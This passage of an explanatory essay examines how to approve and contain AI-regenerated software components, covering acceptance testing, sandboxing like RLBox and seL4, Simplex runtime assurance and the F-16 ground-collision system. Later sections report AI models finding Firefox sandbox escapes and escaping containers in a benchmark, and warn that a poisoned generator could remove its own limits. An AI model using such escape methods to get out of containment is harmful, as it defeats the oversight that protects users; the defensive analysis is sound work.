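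The company could try to demonstrate this rate directly by having experts examine accepted versions. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 900 has a serious fault, it would need about 2,700 versions in a row without one. If each examination cost $10,000, roughly the combined cost of several hundred AI searches of FFmpeg, the total would be $27 million.

Measuring *f* and *m* separately requires much less testing. If the company gives the checks 300 versions known to be faulty and they reject every one, it can be 95% confident that *m* is below 1%. It can estimate *f* from a few hundred ordinary versions. However, the faulty versions have to resemble those the generator produces. Planting 300 buffer overflows, for example, would not show how well the checks detect a missing rule about who may see patients' records. Independent testers should therefore supply many of the faults, preferably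 ones they found in the generator's rejected or withdrawn versions.

Before approving such a scheme, an authority could reasonably ask for:

- a fixed specification and fixed checks, with a record of every version, including those the checks rejected
- results from attackers who work for neither the company nor the maker of its AI model
- at least a year of live use in which regenerated components had no more serious incidents than similar ones that programmers maintained in the ordinary way
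- a tested way to return to an earlier approved version
- authority to examine versions chosen at random and to suspend the approval if one fails

The year of live use should begin with a component whose failure would be a nuisance rather than a danger, such as the image reader in a car's entertainment screen. Even a good result would apply only to that kind of component, and it would also depend on the generator, because a new model could produce faulty versions more often or introduce kinds of fault that the checks had not been tested on. If the company changed its model, the authority would need new estimates of both *f* and *m* before relying on the old approval, unless the checks included a proof of everything that mattered.

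## Can a small stable core contain code that changes?

An authority would have less to approve if a bad version could do little damage. Some engineers therefore propose dividing a product into a small, fixed core and code that the team can regenerate as often as it likes. The core enforces limits on the rest of the product. Because the core stays fixed, people can audit it thoroughly or prove it correct.

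Niels Provos wrote the OpenBSD code in which AI found a 27-year-old fault. In *The day after the zero-days*, Provos (2026) advises defenders to ask what attackers could do after finding any bug, instead of which bugs they will find.

### Confining the image reader

An operating system's kernel gives each running program its own memory. A program can open a file or contact another computer only by asking the kernel. A browser can use this to confine its image reader:

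1. The browser starts the reader as a separate program, without permission to open files or use the network.
2. It sets limits, such as 200 megabytes of memory and two seconds of processor time.
3. It gives the reader the bytes of one picture and an area of memory for the pixels.
4. The reader writes the pixels and reports the picture's width and height.
5. The browser checks those numbers, copies the pixels and closes the reader.

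Some kernels, including the formally verified seL4, grant permissions as separate tokens, each allowing particular operations on one object. A component without a token for the network can't use it, whatever its code does.

Running every component as a separate program takes time and memory. Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues (2020), in *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer*, tested a lighter method, RLBox, on libraries including Firefox's JPEG and PNG readers. RLBox compiles a library so that its instructions can't jump into the rest of the browser or touch memory outside a set region. Pages took 3% longer to appear with RLBox, compared with 13% when the libraries ran as separate programs. Memory use rose by 25% with RLBox, compared with 18% for separate programs, but only while content was loading.

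According to Mozilla's *WebAssembly and Back Again* (2021), Firefox adopted the method for five components. One was Expat, the XML library in which Claude later found a buffer overflow. Mozilla found other components unsuitable because they shared too much memory with the rest of the browser or because any delay was unacceptable.

### What a bad version could still do

If next month's image reader is faulty or malicious, the limits stop some kinds of harm but not others:

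| What goes wrong | Result |
|---|---|
| A picture gives an attacker control of the reader | The attacker can't use the reader to open files or contact other computers |
| Hidden code tries to send a customer's files to a stranger | The kernel refuses access to the files and the network |
| The reader asks for 17 billion bytes of memory or never finishes | The kernel stops it, and the picture doesn't appear |
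| The reader returns the wrong picture | The browser displays it |
| The reader reports a false width or height | The browser is safe only if it checks the numbers correctly |
| The reader exploits a fault in the kernel | The attacker may escape |

Narayan and colleagues write that an attacker who took over an image library "could at worst change how images display". That could be dangerous if the image is a medical scan. A compromised library that handles several images could also alter or leak the others. RLBox therefore puts images from different websites in separate sandboxes, although a fresh sandbox for every image added too much overhead.

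If the reader reports a picture size of 10,000 by 10,000 pixels but the memory area holds only a million, the browser must reject the picture. The browser must also copy the two numbers before checking them. Otherwise, a malicious reader could report a small size, then change the numbers after the check but before the browser uses them.

Google removed the sandbox around its GIF reader after translating the code into Rust. A team that regenerates its reader every month has more reason to keep a sandbox, because it has to trust new code each time.

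### A simple program in reserve

A sandbox can stop a faulty program, but the user still needs a result. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) shows how to get one, using list sorting as an example. A fast, unverified program may rearrange the items but can't add, delete or alter any. When it finishes, a small verified program goes through the list once to check the order. If the order is wrong or time runs out, a slow verified program sorts the list instead.

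The result is correct whichever fast program the team installs, so the team could replace that program daily. The trick of returning an empty list doesn't work here because the fast program can't delete anything.

Image readers have no equally fast check. To verify every pixel, the core would generally have to decode the file itself, which would make the other reader's output redundant. A slow, trusted reader could still take over when the fast reader crashed and check a random sample of the fast reader's images.

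Machines that move need a different test, because a computer often can't check whether a steering command is correct. It may be able to check whether the machine could still recover after carrying it out, and the Simplex design relies on this check. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes Simplex as a way to upgrade a running factory's software safely even when the new software has errors.

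Factories with strict reliability requirements usually ran copies of a program on several computers and used the majority's answer. Sha and colleagues point out that this makes upgrades difficult. If engineers upgrade one computer out of three, the other two outvote it, so the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade two and the new program has a bug, the two upgraded computers can outvote the one that is still correct.

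Simplex has a complex controller that normally runs the machine, a simple controller that can only keep it safe, and a decision module that chooses between them. Consider a car approaching a wall at 20 meters per second, with brakes that slow it by 8 meters per second every second. The simple controller just brakes. A car with speed *v* and braking rate *a* stops within

*v*²/(2*a*) = 20²/16 = 25 meters.

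The decision module must brake before the wall is 25 meters away, because the complex controller might accelerate the car between checks. If the module checks ten times a second and the car accelerates at 3 meters per second every second, the car would travel another 2 meters before the next check and reach 20.3 meters per second. It would then need 25.8 meters to stop. The module must therefore apply the brakes when the wall is about 27.8 meters away. At greater distances, the complex controller can do anything the car is physically capable of.

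This calculation doesn't depend on the complex controller's code. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) conclude that engineers can change the complex controller without verifying the safety mechanism again. They add that engineers still need some confidence in that controller.

The guarantee depends on the brakes. On a wet road that halves their effect, the car needs 50 meters to stop. If the module still waited until 27.8 meters, the car would hit the wall at about 48 kilometers an hour. Sha also requires that the complex software can't corrupt the simple controller or make it run late. *S3A* (2012) puts the simple controller on a separate chip and watches the complex one for signs of malware.

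Even the backup can change in some designs. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues replaced a proof that the backup controller is safe with checks during operation. The system accepts a new plan only after confirming that it is safe, and otherwise continues with the last plan that passed. In simulations, this prevented collisions between F-16s controlled by neural networks that sometimes gave unsafe commands.

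### Runtime assurance in fighter aircraft

In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a tight turn, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) leveled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Auto GCAS continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began to recover immediately, and compares that path with a digital terrain map. When the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It returns control once the aircraft is clear. The F-16 version always uses this one maneuver, which makes it easier to verify and easier for pilots to understand. The pilot corresponds to the unverifiable complex controller in Simplex.

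Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of the company's Israeli branch repeated those figures in December 2026 while announcing that Israel would install the system. The count comes from a company that helped develop Auto GCAS, and it doesn't include crashes the system failed to prevent. But preventing even a dozen crashes is an impressive result for one fixed maneuver.

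A stable core protects only against the dangers its designers planned for. Kevin Price of the US Air Force Research Laboratory said the ground-collision system had "essentially solved the issue of ground collisions" on the F-16 models that carried it. The system did not prevent collisions in the air, which had destroyed about one F-16 a year on average. The laboratory had developed a system for both dangers, but there was still no suitable data link between aircraft.

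Hobbs and colleagues list the developers' priorities, in order, as doing no harm, not interfering and preventing collisions. A pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off. To decide which recoveries were unnecessary, the developers had pilots dive toward the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. They settled on intervening less than 1.5 seconds before recovery would become impossible.

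Auto GCAS is good evidence that a fixed core can control a component nobody can verify, but pilots don't try to trick it into failing to detect the ground. An attacker who controlled the flight program might look for gaps in the terrain map or feed the system false positions.

### What should stay fixed?

Sha and colleagues call a function critical if an incorrect version can create a hazard, a condition that could lead to damage or injury. A team can also consider how many people and programs depend on the component, how clearly it can be specified, and how easily the team could reverse any harm.

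A clear specification can support either regenerating a component or keeping it in the stable core. Regeneration is safer because the team can check each new version against the specification, but the component also suits the core because someone can prove it correct. When the specification is unclear, the team has a reason to keep important code, because that code may be the only record of what it should do.

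| Component | If it fails | Dependents | Specification | Reversal | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic library | Attackers may read secrets | Many programs | Clear for results, harder for timing | Nobody can make leaked data secret again | Keep fixed, with small repairs |
| Infusion pump controller | A patient may die | The patient and hospital staff | Clear dose limits, less clear treatment decisions | Often impossible | Fix the dose limiter and alarms |
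| Restaurant's web page | Visitors see the wrong menu | A few visitors | Loose | Restore the old page in minutes | Regenerate freely |
| One-off script that renames photos | It may delete them | One person | Often vague | Impossible without a copy | Generate when needed and run on copies |

Sha's example of an infusion pump shows why a team may have to divide a component. The pump gives painkillers when a patient presses a button. Nobody can verify the patient's decisions, so the pump has to be safe however often the patient presses. A fixed limiter could block excessive doses whatever a regenerated scheduling program requested. But it wouldn't prevent a dose too small to relieve pain, or one within the general limit but dangerous for that patient. If the scheduling program can cause such harm, it isn't a good candidate for frequent regeneration either.

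A team can sometimes make harm reversible. For example, if the script can reach only copies of the photos, its owner can delete the results and try again. A web page that takes card payments needs stricter treatment, because its code handles valuable data even when it works as intended.

### How the division can fail

A regenerated component still has to exchange data with the core, and every exchange is an opportunity for attack. Narayan and colleagues made numerous mistakes in handling these exchanges in Firefox, and found many only after building a tool to detect them. In an example from *Compartmentalization-Aware Automated Program Repair* (2026), a confined video library returns an empty memory address to the trusted part of FFmpeg. The trusted part will normally crash if it uses the address without checking it.

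Larger interfaces need more checks. If a team has a 1% chance of mishandling each function a component exposes, its chance of making at least one mistake is 6% with six functions and 56% with 82. Singla and Davis compared rewritten packages that exposed about six functions on average with originals that exposed about 82. An interface can grow if a team adds an exchange for every new feature.

The interface is especially large in Chrome's V8 engine, which sandboxes much of its working memory. *Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection* (2025) explains that an attacker inside the sandbox can target any trusted code that uses sandboxed data, including all of JavaScript's built-in functions.

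Permissions tend to grow too. An image reader might get network access to download missing color settings, then file access to save them. Ciocarlie and colleagues report that the security policies supplied with most Linux distributions are either too permissive or too complicated to adapt, and that administrators often disable or bypass them. The researchers expect AI to write a suitable policy for each system. A team that regenerates its code should not let the generator grant new permissions to the programs it writes, because a poisoned generator could then remove the limits meant to contain it.

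Some components can do serious harm with only the permissions they need. Narayan and colleagues consider it largely useless to sandbox a browser's JavaScript engine, because whoever controls the engine already controls the web page. Narrower permissions can help in other cases. In 2020, attackers hijacked more than 130 Twitter accounts through an internal tool that could change any user's account. Provos proposes letting support staff open only the customer record attached to their current request, so an attacker who took over one employee's account would reach only that customer's record.

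The core can also contain faults, and attackers have years to study it. If they have the 72% chance calculated earlier of taking over at least one of twelve monthly versions, and a 5% chance of knowing a way out of the sandbox, their chance of a complete break-in is 0.72 × 0.05, or 3.6%. But once they know a way out, it may work with every later version until someone repairs the core.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* shows the strengths and weaknesses of layered defenses in 2026. AI found several ways out of Firefox's sandboxes, including one through the code that checks values leaving RLBox. It also found that an attacker who controlled a web page's process could make the privileged part of Firefox decode a picture for use as wallpaper, so a fault in the image reader would occur outside the sandbox. But Mozilla's logs recorded many escape attempts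 that failed because of an earlier change to the browser's design.

Other tests also support keeping the sandbox. Anthropic reports that Firefox exploits written by Claude worked only in a test version without the browser's sandbox. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) tested containers, a common way to isolate programs on servers. AI models reliably escaped through common configuration mistakes. The first models tested never solved the hardest tasks, but Claude Mythos Preview, with a budget 40 times larger, later did so well that the test could no longer measure its limits. The researchers had put a known weakness in every container, so the results don't show that models can escape from well-configured ones.

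### Keeping a record of failures

A year without a break-in wouldn't show that the division works, because perhaps nobody attacked. A company needs to record each time a regenerated component fails or an attacker takes it over, along with:

- what the component tried to do and which limit, if any, stopped it
- whether harm came from a permitted action, a mistake at the interface or a fault in the core
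- whether the core stopped a component that was working properly
- any permissions or interface functions that the team had added since the previous version

If attackers took over 60 components and none escaped, the company could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of similar takeovers would lead to an escape. This assumes that later attackers are no more skilled and that nobody weakens the limits. The company should also have testers attack the core directly, starting with full control of a confined component. Mozilla, for example, pays researchers who bypass its library sandbox, even if they haven't found a fault in the library.

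The company should keep the same record for sandboxed components that it repairs in the ordinary way, as a comparison, because a sandbox also limits the harm from stable code. If regenerated components failed more often but caused no more harm outside their limits, the core would be containing the extra faults. If most of the harm came from wrong pictures, wrong doses or other permitted actions, a stronger sandbox wouldn't help, and the company would have to check those results more carefully or regenerate the components less often.
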